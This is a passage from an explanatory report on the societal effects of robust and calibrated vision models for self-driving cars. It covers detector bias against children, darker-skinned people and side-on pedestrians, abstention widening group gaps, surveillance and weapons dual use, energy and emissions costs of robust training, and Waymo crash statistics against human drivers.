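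Wilson and colleagues also had only 100 darker-skinned people in their validation images, and calculate that confirming a five-point gap would take about 4,000. Only 15 of the 100 appeared at night, and the gap was reversed in the night images. Giving darker-skinned people three times the weight in training raised strict precision from 53.5% to 58.3% for darker-skinned people and from 59.8% to 63.4% for lighter-skinned people.

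Small samples also affect the results for bad weather. The average age gap for Li and colleagues' detectors was almost the same in rain (21.6 points) as in dry weather (21.3). Three of the detectors no longer showed a significant gap in rain, and Li and colleagues suggest that rain may reduce bias. But every miss rate for children in rain is a multiple of 5%, so there were probably only about 20 children. The researchers left out fog because annotators can't reliably judge age or skin tone through it.

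In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) avoided the labelling problem by studying posture. They ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were biased against people with their legs together, people with straight arms and people seen from the side. The bias against people seen from the side is worrying because someone crossing in front of a car is usually side-on, as Elaine Herzberg was in Tempe. Hidden legs and feet reduced detection more than a hidden head did. Cascade R-CNN had both the lowest miss rate and the smallest biases, so developers don't always have to trade accuracy for fairness.

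All three studies tested research models on single images. A car that tracks people over many frames with several sensors could have smaller or different gaps.

### How abstaining can widen a gap

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, found that letting a model decline uncertain cases, as the Thai eye-screening system did, often further disadvantages the groups it handles badly. They tested models on five collections of photographs, texts and X-rays. Abstaining raised average accuracy on all five. But when the task was to name the hair colour of celebrities in photographs, accuracy for the worst-served group fell as the model abstained more. On a language task, answering only the half of cases with the highest confidence raised accuracy for the second-worst group from 77% to 95%, but for the worst group only from 65% to 75%.

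This happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. One of the tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors often treat the fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then predicts with high confidence that patients who have fluid but no tube have no fluid. These patients are the most likely to need a diagnosis.

Suppose 1,000 patients have fluid, 900 with a tube and 100 without. The figures are invented.

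| | With a tube | Without a tube | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the model always answers | 810 of 900 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 87% |
| Right when it answers only if confident | 720 of 750 (96%) | 20 of 50 (40%) | 92.5% |

Among the patients without a tube, the model was hesitant about most of its right answers and sure of most of its wrong ones, so abstaining removed the wrong cases. Jones and colleagues describe this with the margin $m$, which is the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. With a confidence threshold $\tau$, accuracy on the answered cases is

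$$\frac{P(m\ge\tau)}{P(m\ge\tau)+P(m\le-\tau)}$$

A group with many large negative margins gains little from a higher threshold, and may lose.

Accuracy on the answered cases makes abstention look worse than it is, though, because abstaining can't create new mistakes. In the example, the model's errors among patients without a tube fall from 40 to 30, and those patients are better off if doctors handle the referred cases well. But errors among the other patients fall from 90 to 30, so patients without a tube go from being four times as likely as the others to get a wrong answer to nine times as likely. They could also end up worse off if doctors stop checking the model's answers because they know it declines hard cases.

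Jones and colleagues had more success when they first trained the model to do about equally well on every group, by minimising the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x),y)\mid g\big]$$

With these models, abstaining improved accuracy for every group. The method needs group labels during training, and hospitals and carmakers often don't have them.

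### Wheelchair users and other unusual pedestrians

An anomaly detector flags whatever is rare in its training data, which can include some groups of people. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 100 of 10,000 pedestrians, a false alarm rate of 1%. If 50 of the pedestrians use wheelchairs and the detector flags 25 of them, the false alarm rate for wheelchair users is 50%, which the overall rate doesn't show.

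Experiments on other data suggest that this could happen. In tests described in *FairOD* (2020), a group's anomaly scores rose as its share of the data shrank, and the paper calls the result over-flagging of minorities. *Fair Anomaly Detection For Imbalanced Groups* (2024) reports that most existing methods tend to label normal members of the smaller group as anomalies. The effect isn't universal. In *Foundations for Unfairness in Anomaly Detection* (2024), which covers two detectors and two collections of face photographs, more than 70% of 222 group results were fair by the paper's standard. But one detector flagged bearded people at 3.2 times the expected rate in one collection and treated them relatively fairly in the other.

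There is little evidence about wheelchair users on real roads. Li and colleagues left out disability because annotators can't identify it consistently from a car's camera. *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility* (Ibrahimi, Masso and Kesselring, 2026) says that people with reduced mobility remain underrepresented in research on automated vehicles. Tyson (2025), speaking for an American disability-rights group in *DREDF Remarks on Autonomous Vehicle Policy*, mentions "modeling and anecdotes" of automated cars speeding up when they meet a wheelchair user, but gives no figures. Disability Rights UK quotes the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, as warning that training may not cover the full variety of wheelchairs and mobility scooters. None of these sources measures how often a driving system flags wheelchair users, and none of the anomaly experiments tests unusual clothing.

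Some benchmarks build this problem into their definition of an anomaly. In *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection*, Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues (2024) count rare object classes as anomalies, which lets them test on real scenes without inserting objects into them. Under that rule, anyone who appears rarely enough in the data is an anomaly.

An anomaly flag might protect a wheelchair user by making a car slow down. A confident wrong label could be more dangerous, and *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification* (2026) warns that classifiers with a fixed list of labels can be very confident when labeling mobility aids absent from their training data. On a security camera, the same flag could bring a guard or a police officer to the wheelchair user.

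### Reliable surveillance and weapons

Training that helps a car recognise a partly hidden lorry can also help a camera recognise a masked face. *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Albert, Penney and colleagues, 2020) argues that defending classifiers against "attackers" can harm people with good reasons to attack. For example, photographers can alter pictures of a protest so that software fails to find the faces in them, but a network that resists small deliberate changes would still find them.

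In a hypothetical arms race, protesters wear masks and the state adopts software that recognises partly covered faces. The protesters switch to clothing with patterns that confuse the detector, and the state responds with a robustness toolkit released by Baidu, the company behind the Apollo driving software. When the protesters try specially printed glasses, the state turns to identifying people by their irises or the way they walk. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unaltered images, so a police force that trained its software this way might recognise fewer ordinary faces.

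The main reply is that unreliable surveillance also hurts people. Wilson and colleagues recount a test in which Amazon's face recognition software wrongly matched several darker-skinned members of the US Congress to police mugshots. In *WIDER-FAIR*, Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026) labelled 16,256 images and found that face detectors still did notably worse on Black people's faces. If police are going to use such software anyway, better accuracy and well-calibrated probabilities could spare some innocent people from arrest.

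The strength of that reply depends on what the system is for. Albert and colleagues cite a 2019 New York Times report on China's use of AI to profile a minority, with 500,000 face scans in one month. To illustrate with invented accuracy figures, suppose 10,000 of those scans showed members of the minority. A fragile system that flags 70% of them and 1% of everyone else produces 7,000 correct flags and 4,900 false ones. A more reliable system that flags 95% and 0.1% produces 9,500 correct flags and 490 false ones. The more reliable system falsely flags 4,410 fewer people and correctly flags 2,500 more. It does more harm overall if a correct flag is more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a false one, which is likely if officers release people flagged by mistake and detain the rest. The reply is clearly weakest where the system's purpose is harmful. It is much stronger for a search for one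 murder suspect, where nearly all the harm comes from false matches.

Weapons also pose a problem because a military may use a more reliable system more often. If a drone's classifier picks the wrong target in 10% of strikes, it makes 10 errors in 100 strikes. If a better classifier halves the error rate but commanders order 300 strikes, it makes 15. Albert and colleagues note that the US Defense Department's research agency announced a challenge in 2019 to build defences against deception, without saying who might be deceiving the systems. The challenge is evidence of military interest in robustness, but they describe no weapon that uses it, so there is no record of strikes to test either argument.

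The reply is also weak for software that flags "abnormal" behaviour. *Towards Fair Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) points out that people flagged by such software come under suspicion. Someone with an unusual walk is unlike most of the training data, so flagging her isn't an error by the detector's standard, and a more reliable detector would flag her more consistently. *FairOD* adds that the bias can reinforce itself, because police who watch a group more closely will find more to flag.

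Albert and colleagues want companies to refuse to harden systems for clients who would use them against protesters, and to build in logs of how clients use the software. They admit that the spyware trade has been hard to restrain with voluntary rules. Also, a company can refuse only if it knows its clients, and researchers who publish a general training method usually don't know who will use it.

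## Energy, emissions and money

Computing cost is the last of the four effects predicted in broader impact statements. A developer trains each version of a network once, but every car in a fleet runs it for every hour on the road. A method that costs little to train can therefore still use a great deal of energy.

### What each method costs

The table gives rough costs as multiples of ordinary training and of running one network once.

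| Method | Training | Each use |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 1.15 | 1 |
| AugMix | 1.27 (perhaps 3 with its extra loss) | 1 |
| Adversarial training, seven attack steps | 6.4 to 6.9 | 1 |
| Adversarial training, ten steps and a costlier loss | 9 | 1 |
| "Free" adversarial training | 1 | 1 |
| Ensemble of $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ |
| $S$ stochastic passes | 1 | $S$ |
| Single-pass uncertainty methods | Slightly over 1 | Slightly over 1 |
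| Temperature scaling | 1, plus one run over the calibration set | 1 |

*IPMix* (2023), which presents a related mixing method, reports that one epoch, or pass through the training images, took 3,764 seconds with ordinary training, 4,310 with PixMix and 4,762 with AugMix. PixMix does less processing than AugMix because it alters each image about twice on average, while AugMix can make up to nine alterations. *PixMix* claims a low overhead and a lower environmental impact, but gives no timings. Its developers also saved time by downloading existing pictures, since generating new feature visualizations during training was substantially slower.

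A 15% overhead per epoch may understate the total if PixMix needs more epochs. On ImageNet, *PixMix* trained an already trained network for another 90 epochs and *IPMix* used 180, because such methods may take longer to converge. A method that takes 15% longer per epoch and needs twice as many epochs takes 2.3 times as long overall. Time is only a rough guide to energy, since a graphics processor (GPU) waiting for the next mixed image draws less power than one that is training.

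*An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) notes that the extra loss in AugMix's full version needs more than one forward pass (a run of the network from image to output). The multiple of 3 in the table is a guess, based on the full version needing three times the memory.

An ensemble of five networks costs five times as much to train and to run as a single network. Expanding it to ten would double the cost for little gain, judging by Ovadia and colleagues' results. Repeated stochastic passes need only one trained network. The software runs it several times on the same image, randomly switching off some units each time, and treats disagreement between the answers as uncertainty. The extra cost therefore comes entirely from running the network.

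Both methods become cheaper if only part of the network is repeated. If that part accounts for a share $h$ of the computation, $S$ repeats cost

$$(1-h)+Sh$$

Running only the last 20% of a network five times takes 0.8 + 5 × 0.2 = 1.8 times the computation of a single full pass, instead of 5 times. But if fog corrupts the features from the shared 80%, all five answers are based on the same corrupted features.

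Temperature scaling takes almost no compute. Training on an image takes about as much compute as three forward passes, so running the network once on the 5,000 images that Guo and colleagues used takes about as much as training on 1,700 images once. The anomaly-informed version on the racing car needs more compute because it runs the safety predictor on nine versions of each image and also uses an autoencoder.

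### Why adversarial training costs so much more

Each attack step of adversarial training runs the image through the network, works backwards to find which pixel changes would increase the loss, and makes a small change in that direction. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) estimate in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that training with $K$ steps takes about $K+1$ times as much computation as ordinary training, or about eight times as much for seven steps. In their tests, seven-step training took 6.9 times as long as ordinary training on CIFAR-10 (5,418 minutes compared with 780) and 6.4 times as long on CIFAR-100.

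A finer count explains why the measured multiples are below eight. In ordinary training, the backward pass takes about twice as much work as the forward pass, for a total of three units. An attack step needs to know only how the pixels affect the loss, not how the weights do, so its backward pass takes about one unit and the whole step takes two. The multiple is then

$$\frac{3+2K}{3}$$

or 5.7 for seven steps. The measured times fall between the two estimates. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) measured 27 units for a ten-step method, or nine times ordinary training. The attack steps account for about 20 of those units. Another six go on a loss that uses both the clean and the attacked image.

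Shafahi and colleagues removed nearly all of this overhead. Their "free" method computes the pixel changes in the same backward pass that updates the weights. It trains on each batch of images several times in a row, so that the attack can build up, and cuts the number of epochs to match. With eight repeats, training took 785 minutes, and the network classified 46.8% of attacked images correctly, compared with 45.8% for seven-step training. Accuracy on clean images was 86.0%, down from 95.0% with ordinary training.

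Whether "free" adversarial training is free also depends on the comparison. *Fast is better than free* (2020) reports that the method needed over ten hours on CIFAR-10 and two days on ImageNet, while ordinary training could take minutes and hours respectively. The paper's alternative uses a single attack step, which cut the times to six minutes and 12 hours, according to *Initializing Perturbations in Multiple Directions for Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). A carmaker worried mainly about fog has little reason to use even this faster method, because adversarial training gives weak results on ordinary corruptions.

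### Tuning runs and retraining

Published overheads compare one training run with another, but a project usually needs many. If an ordinary run uses energy $E$, and a developer replaces $R_0$ ordinary runs with $R$ runs that each cost $m$ times as much, the extra energy is

$$(mR-R_0)\,E$$

PixMix's developers tried nine combinations of two settings on CIFAR-100. Nine PixMix runs use about as much energy as ten ordinary ones, so the search used far more energy than the 15% that PixMix adds to a single run. But error on corrupted images ranged only from 30.5% to 31.6%, so another developer could reasonably skip the search and use the published settings.

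*Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate that a full automated search for the best design of one language network could emit as much as several average cars do over their lifetimes. Few papers count such work, but *The Costs of Reproducibility in Music Separation Research* (2026) includes prototypes and unreported versions of the model in its project total.

Retraining also multiplies the overhead. A carmaker may retrain after changing a camera, entering a new city or discovering a new kind of failure. Wang and colleagues' adjustable adversarial training would avoid some of these runs.

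*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) gives a simple way to estimate a run's energy:

$$E=P_{\text{rated}}\times u\times \text{PUE}\times t$$

$P_{\text{rated}}$ is the server's rated power, $u$ the average share of it in use (about 75% for GPUs), and $t$ the running time. PUE, or power usage effectiveness, accounts for the energy used by cooling and power distribution. It is about 1.1 at the largest companies' data centres, while the music study used 1.5 for its academic computing platform. A 6 kW server running for 100 hours would use 495 kWh at a large company and 675 kWh on the academic platform.

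Training a typical image classifier takes little energy by these standards. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* (2026) measured 0.394 kWh per epoch for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, or 118 kWh for 300 epochs. PixMix would add about 17 kWh. Seven-step adversarial training would bring the total to roughly 800 kWh.

### The model in *Data Centers on Wheels*

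Sudhakar, Sze and Karaman (2022), in *Data Centers on Wheels*, estimated the emissions from the computers in a future worldwide fleet of automated cars. Their model multiplies four inputs:

$$G=\alpha\,N\,P\,Q\,I$$

$G$ is annual emissions in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), $N$ is the number of cars, $P$ is the computer's power in watts, $Q$ is the hours each car drives per day, and $I$ is the emissions in grams per kWh of electricity. The constant $\alpha = 3.65\times10^{-7}$ converts the units.

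In their best-known case, one billion cars drive for an hour a day with an 840 W computer. The electricity comes to

$$10^9\times0.84\text{ kW}\times365\text{ h}\approx307\text{ TWh a year}$$

MIT News' *Computers that power self-driving cars* describes the resulting emissions as about the same as data centres "currently" produce, but the comparison is with 2018. Sudhakar and colleagues matched emissions, not electricity use. They put data centres in 2018 at 0.14 billion tonnes of emissions and 205 TWh of electricity, which implies 683 g per kWh, but used about 457 g per kWh for the cars. At equal emissions, the cars therefore use 50% more electricity than the data centres. To match the data centres' electricity use, each car's computer would have to use about 560 W.

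Data centres' electricity use has grown a great deal since then. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, so the same billion cars would now use 63% as much.

Sudhakar and colleagues also ran a million simulations in which 95% of the world's 1.2 billion vehicles are automated. They conclude that each vehicle's computer must use less than 1.2 kW for total emissions to stay below those of data centres in 2018 in 90% of scenarios. That limit looks too high. With their average inputs (1.14 billion cars, 0.79 hours a day and 471 g per kWh), computers using 1.2 kW would emit 0.19 billion tonnes a year, a third more than data centres did. Emissions would match those of data centres at about 0.9 kW.

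The cause seems to be how they derived the limit. They took the scenarios in which emissions equalled the 2018 figure and found that the power was below 1.2 kW in 90% of them. A 1.2 kW computer would therefore match data centres only in scenarios where people drive unusually little. Keeping emissions below the 2018 figure in 90% of scenarios, given their range of driving hours, would require a limit of about 0.7 kW.

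The power use of real driving computers is harder to establish. Sudhakar and colleagues had little information from companies and asked them to publish at least this figure. Without it, they measured a network on a graphics card, scaled the result to a more efficient car chip, and multiplied by the number of cameras and frames per second. Their smallest workload, eight cameras with ten tasks each, produced about twice the 2018 emissions on average, which implies roughly 1.8 kW per car. A car with a more efficient network or a newer chip could use much less.

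The model leaves out training, manufacturing and the sensors. Lidar can use significant power, so a car that adds it to see better in fog would have a higher total than the formula gives.

For 2050, Sudhakar and colleagues assume that workloads double every three years and electricity gets cleaner at the recent rate. Chip efficiency would then have to double every 1.1 years to keep emissions at the 2018 level, but it had been doubling every 2.8 years in chips for automated cars. Cars also stay on the road for 10 to 20 years, so old computers may have to run new software.

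Computers in self-driving cars use very little energy in total for now. If each of the 3,791 cars in Waymo's flood recall had an 840 W computer and drove 5,000 hours a year, the computers would use 16 GWh a year, about 0.005% of the figure for a billion cars.

### When onboard energy exceeds training energy

Suppose a developer can improve reliability either with a costlier training method or with an extra network on board. The extra network uses more energy when

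$$\Delta P\times V\times H>\Delta E_{\text{train}}$$

where $\Delta P$ is the added power per car, $V$ the number of cars, $H$ the hours each one drives before the next retraining, and $\Delta E_{\text{train}}$ the extra training energy.

In a fleet of 3,800 cars that each drive 5,000 hours a year, a second network that adds 84 W, a tenth of the 840 W each car's computer draws, would use about 1.6 GWh a year (84 W × 3,800 × 5,000 hours). Using a training method that adds 10% to a yearly 1 GWh run instead would take an extra 0.1 GWh. All these inputs are assumptions, and 1 GWh is a lot for a driving network. *A Parallel Alternative for Energy-Efficient Neural Network Training and Inferencing* (2025) cites an estimate of 1.287 GWh for training GPT-3, a large language model.

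The second network uses 16 times as much energy, even without counting its own training. But the result can reverse:

| Case | Extra training energy | Extra onboard energy |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.1 GWh | 1.6 GWh |
| 200 cars instead of 3,800 | 0.1 GWh | 0.08 GWh |
| Two more full-scale runs for tuning | 2.3 GWh | 1.6 GWh |
| Adversarial training at seven times the cost | 6 GWh | 1.6 GWh |
| One billion cars, one hour a day | 0.1 GWh | 30,700 GWh |

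If the training method adds 10% to the energy of a large training run, the extra energy equals what a second network uses across about 240 cars. A small test fleet could use less energy by running the second network. For a company with thousands of cars, the training method is usually the better choice if both make the car equally safe.

For a smaller network, even one car can reverse the result. A 10% overhead on the 118 kWh ResNet-50 run is 12 kWh, which the 84 W network would use in about ten days on one robotaxi. *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI* estimates that all independent ImageNet training runs used about 5.46 GWh in total. If every run had used PixMix, the extra 0.8 GWh would be half of what the 84 W network uses in a year on 3,800 cars.

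Emissions also depend on how the electricity is generated. At the world average of 445 g of CO₂e per kWh, the second network causes about 710 tonnes of CO₂e a year and the training overhead about 45 tonnes. A developer can train where and when electricity is clean, but a car has to compute while it drives. If the training used average electricity and the fleet charged from a grid that emits a twentieth as much per kWh, the second network would cause slightly lower emissions than the training overhead, despite using 16 times the energy.

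A car could save energy by running its full ensemble of five networks only when an anomaly score that takes little compute is high. If that happens on 5% of frames, the car runs an average of 1 + 0.05 × 4 = 1.2 passes per frame. In thick fog, however, the score may be high on every frame, and the computer then has to run all five networks in time to brake. The carmaker saves electricity but still has to buy a computer powerful enough for the worst case.

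### Driving range and money

Onboard computing also drains the battery. If moving the car takes power $P_{\text{move}}$, the computer cuts the range by a share

$$\frac{P_{\text{comp}}}{P_{\text{move}}+P_{\text{comp}}}$$

The loss is greatest in slow traffic, because the computer uses the same power while the car covers less distance. The table assumes a 60 kWh battery and a car that needs 15 kWh to travel 100 km at either speed.

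| Computer | Range at 20 km/h | Range at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 km | 400 km |
| 840 W | 313 km | 379 km |
| 924 W (with the second network) | 306 km | 377 km |
| 1,680 W | 256 km | 360 km |

The second network reduces a city robotaxi's range by about 7 km, which an operator would hardly notice. Doubling the computer's power use reduces it by 56 km, which could mean an extra charging stop during a shift.

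At an assumed $0.15 per kWh, electricity for the second network costs $63 per car per year, or about $240,000 for the fleet. If the extra chip costs $1,000 per car and lasts five years, hardware adds another $760,000 a year. The network would then pay for itself if it prevented one $1 million crash a year. At $0.10 per kWh, the 10% training overhead costs $10,000 a year, so it would be worthwhile even if it prevented far less harm.

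These figures are invented, but they show why energy alone is a poor reason to reject a monitor that works.

### What small laboratories can afford

The number of GPUs often limits a university group more than the electricity bill does. Shafahi and colleagues note that earlier adversarial training on ImageNet had used 53 GPUs in one project and 128 in another. Their version ran on four in about two days. A method that needs less computing can save energy and also let outsiders check a company's claims.

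Smaller overheads also matter when each run is long. At the speeds reported in *IPMix*, 180 epochs would take 7.8 days with ordinary training, 9.0 with PixMix and 15.8 with AugMax, a version of AugMix that searches for harmful mixtures. A group with one machine would need a month and a half to run the PixMix experiment five times to see how much the results vary.

A method's memory requirements can prevent a research group from using it at all. The full version of AugMix, for example, needs three times as much memory per batch, so a laboratory may have to train on smaller batches, which can change the results.

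### Whether cheaper training leads to more training

A rebound effect occurs when people use a technology more because it has become more efficient, which cancels some of the saving. If use grows enough to cancel all of it, economists call the result Jevons' paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency must improve, and demand must be elastic, meaning that people buy much more when the price falls.

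The "free" method made adversarial training on CIFAR-10 about 6.9 times as fast, so total computing would rise only if researchers trained more than 6.9 times as many such networks. That could happen, because many groups that couldn't afford adversarial training can now. Shafahi and colleagues didn't study how much more of it researchers went on to do.

Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025) argue in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* that technical efficiency alone won't ensure that AI's overall environmental harm falls, because companies can use the savings to expand. They respond partly to Patterson and colleagues, who predicted in 2022 that the carbon footprint of machine-learning training would "plateau, then shrink" as models, chips and data centres improved. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Google reported emissions 48% above their 2019 level, mainly because its data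 centres used more energy.

*The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) quotes Google's claim that the energy used by a median text prompt to its Gemini assistant fell 33-fold in a year. Total energy for those prompts would have risen only if people sent more than 33 times as many. But Google warned that rising energy demand from AI could make it harder to cut emissions.

Growth in computing use after an efficiency gain doesn't prove that the gain caused it. AI systems also became more capable over the same period, and people might have used them more even at the old cost. To measure the rebound, researchers would need to estimate how much computing power companies would have bought without the improvement. *Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (2026) says only that rebound effects may offset the savings partly or fully.

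Luccioni and colleagues themselves discuss the best historical objection. Koomey and Masanet recalled that forecasters during the dot-com boom wrongly predicted soaring electricity use by computers because they had bad data and underestimated efficiency gains. Luccioni and colleagues accept the warning about data but doubt that AI must follow the same course. Data centres' electricity use rose from 205 TWh in 2018 to 485 TWh in 2025, which supports their doubt, though these figures include much besides AI.

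Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, questions whether the effect is purely negative. The extra use may be worth having, as with a driving computer. Sudhakar and colleagues suggest that engineers who make a network twice as fast may run it twice as often to increase safety. This saves no energy, but going from 10 to 20 frames a second lets the car react up to 0.05 seconds sooner, and a car at 110 km/h travels 1.5 metres in that time.

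### Whether better cars lead to more driving

Reliable self-driving cars could also change how far people travel. People could work or sleep on the way, and children and older people could travel alone, which could increase driving. More car sharing and shorter routes found by software could reduce it. Sudhakar and colleagues cite projections ranging from a 35% fall in driving to a 40% rise. Their scenarios up to 2050 assume a 14% rise, due to extra travel by people who currently have trouble getting around.

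The change in driving could affect energy use more than the computer does. Suppose an electric car uses 6 kWh to drive for an hour at an average of 40 km/h, and automation adds a computer that draws 840 W.

| Change in driving | Change in total energy |
|---|---|
| 35% less | 26% less |
| None | 14% more |
| 14% more | 30% more |
| 40% more | 60% more |

Driving would have to fall by about 12% to offset the computer. The table leaves out savings from smoother driving and assumes that people already used electric cars. If a robotaxi replaced a petrol car, emissions could fall even with more driving.

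More driving can cancel a safety gain in the same way. If automated cars crash 20% less often per kilometre but people travel 40% further, the number of crashes rises by 12%. The crash rate would have to fall by 29% to keep the number constant. But some of the extra trips would replace journeys in more dangerous vehicles, and others would let people reach a job or a hospital they couldn't reach before. Crashes per kilometre wouldn't show the increase in crashes, so a regulator would also need to look at the total and weigh it against the value of those trips.

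## Crash records, safety cases and regulation

To compare crash rates, a regulator needs to know how far automated cars have driven. Companies that run them in the US must report crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report mileage. Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily, so the best evidence on automated driving comes from one company's cars.

### Waymo's record against human drivers

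Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. The table compares its crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The counts and intervals follow from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals do not include uncertainty in the human rate.

| Outcome | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
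| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |

Waymo's researchers take crash figures for human drivers from police records in the areas where its cars operate. They exclude freeways and give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also count the vehicles involved rather than the number of crashes. In 2022 about 5.9 million police-reported US crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, so comparing a robotaxi's crashes per mile with the number of human crashes per mile would make its crash rate relative to human drivers look almost 1.8 times as high as it is.

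About 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so the researchers raise the injury-crash figure for human drivers to allow for them. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers differs between cities mostly because the human injury crash rate differs. Waymo's rate ranges only from 0.52 per million miles in Austin to 0.86 in Los Angeles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles.

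The results have been stable as the fleet has grown. According to Waymo's summary, a peer-reviewed 2025 paper by its researchers found 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians over 56.7 million miles. The latest figures are 96% and 93%. However, the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo's cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, although its crash rate per million miles is falling.

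### Independent checks and criticisms

Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) made a separate comparison, *Rise of the machines*, for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Operators of automated cars report scrapes that most drivers would ignore, so the researchers read each report and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name on it.

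By that standard, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes in about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With only 64 crashes, random variation alone means the true reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. The researchers' judgements add uncertainty that this range doesn't include.

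IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two figures measure different outcomes. The IIHS study, by Teoh and colleagues, also compared Waymo with human drivers across the whole urban area, without giving more weight to the dense streets where robotaxis often drive. Dense areas usually have more crashes per mile, so the study's human benchmark may be too low for San Francisco.

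Another criticism is that an empty car has nobody inside to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 52% of driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. Among the more serious crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty automated car, 44% of those with an occupied one and 66% of those involving human drivers. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between automated and human-driven cars.

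Based on Jang's figures, if every driverless car had carried a passenger, injuries might have been 1.56 times as common (44% of crashes instead of the overall 28%). Waymo would then have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, a reduction of 72% compared with human drivers. This is only a rough estimate, because it applies a ratio from 167 crashes in 2021–2024 to a larger and newer set. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not a car is empty, and that crashes with airbag deployment have fallen by about as much as injury crashes.

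The average human driver may also be too easy a benchmark, because the average includes drunk drivers and old cars. A study led by the insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, partly addresses this by comparing Waymo with human drivers in the newest cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports from that study that Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder benchmark, but nobody has a good figure for how many miles they drive.

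Rear-end crashes remain the weakest part of Waymo's record. They make up 88 of its 183 injury crashes, and its cars have them 48% less often than human drivers do. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often.

### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it hasn't driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles.

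The rule of three shows how far a fleet with no fatal crashes must drive to support a claim about this rate. If fatal crashes happen independently at a rate of $r$ per mile, the chance of none in $n$ miles is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time satisfies

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad r=\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

A fleet would have to drive about 3/0.000000011 = 273 million miles without a fatal crash to claim, with 95% confidence, a rate below 1.1 per 100 million miles. For a rate below 1.4 per 100 million, the distance is 214 million miles. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Waymo's 50 million miles from those years show only that its rate was probably below 6 per 100 million, a limit four or five times the human rate.

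Each fatal crash raises the distance:

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.1 per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 273 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Even a good fleet will often have a fatal crash before it reaches 273 million miles. If its true rate is half the human one, it has only a 22% chance of getting that far without one. (The national rate also includes rural roads and freeways, so a robotaxi company would need a local figure.)

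The calculation assumes that the cars stay the same. Waymo drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so driving 273 million would take roughly 16 months. The company would replace the software well before then. Its crash figures therefore pool all releases, so a dangerous new release could have little effect on the total.

### Crediting a gain to one component

A fleet's crash record can't separate the effect of an anomaly detector or better-calibrated probabilities from the effects of other changes made during the same period. Suppose Waymo added a detector and its injury crash rate fell by 10% over the next six months. In that time, the company might also have changed its maps, its prediction software and the streets it serves.

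A randomised comparison could separate them. Waymo could install the detector in a random half of its cars and keep everything else the same, including where and when they drive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each half must drive about

$$n\approx\frac{7.84\,(r_1+r_2)}{(r_1-r_2)^2}$$

miles, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the crash rates without and with the detector. Starting from Waymo's 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, this gives:

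| Injury crashes prevented by the detector | Miles for each half | Time at 200 million miles a year in total |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70 million | 8 months |
| 20% | 530 million | 5 years |
| 10% | 2.2 billion | 22 years |

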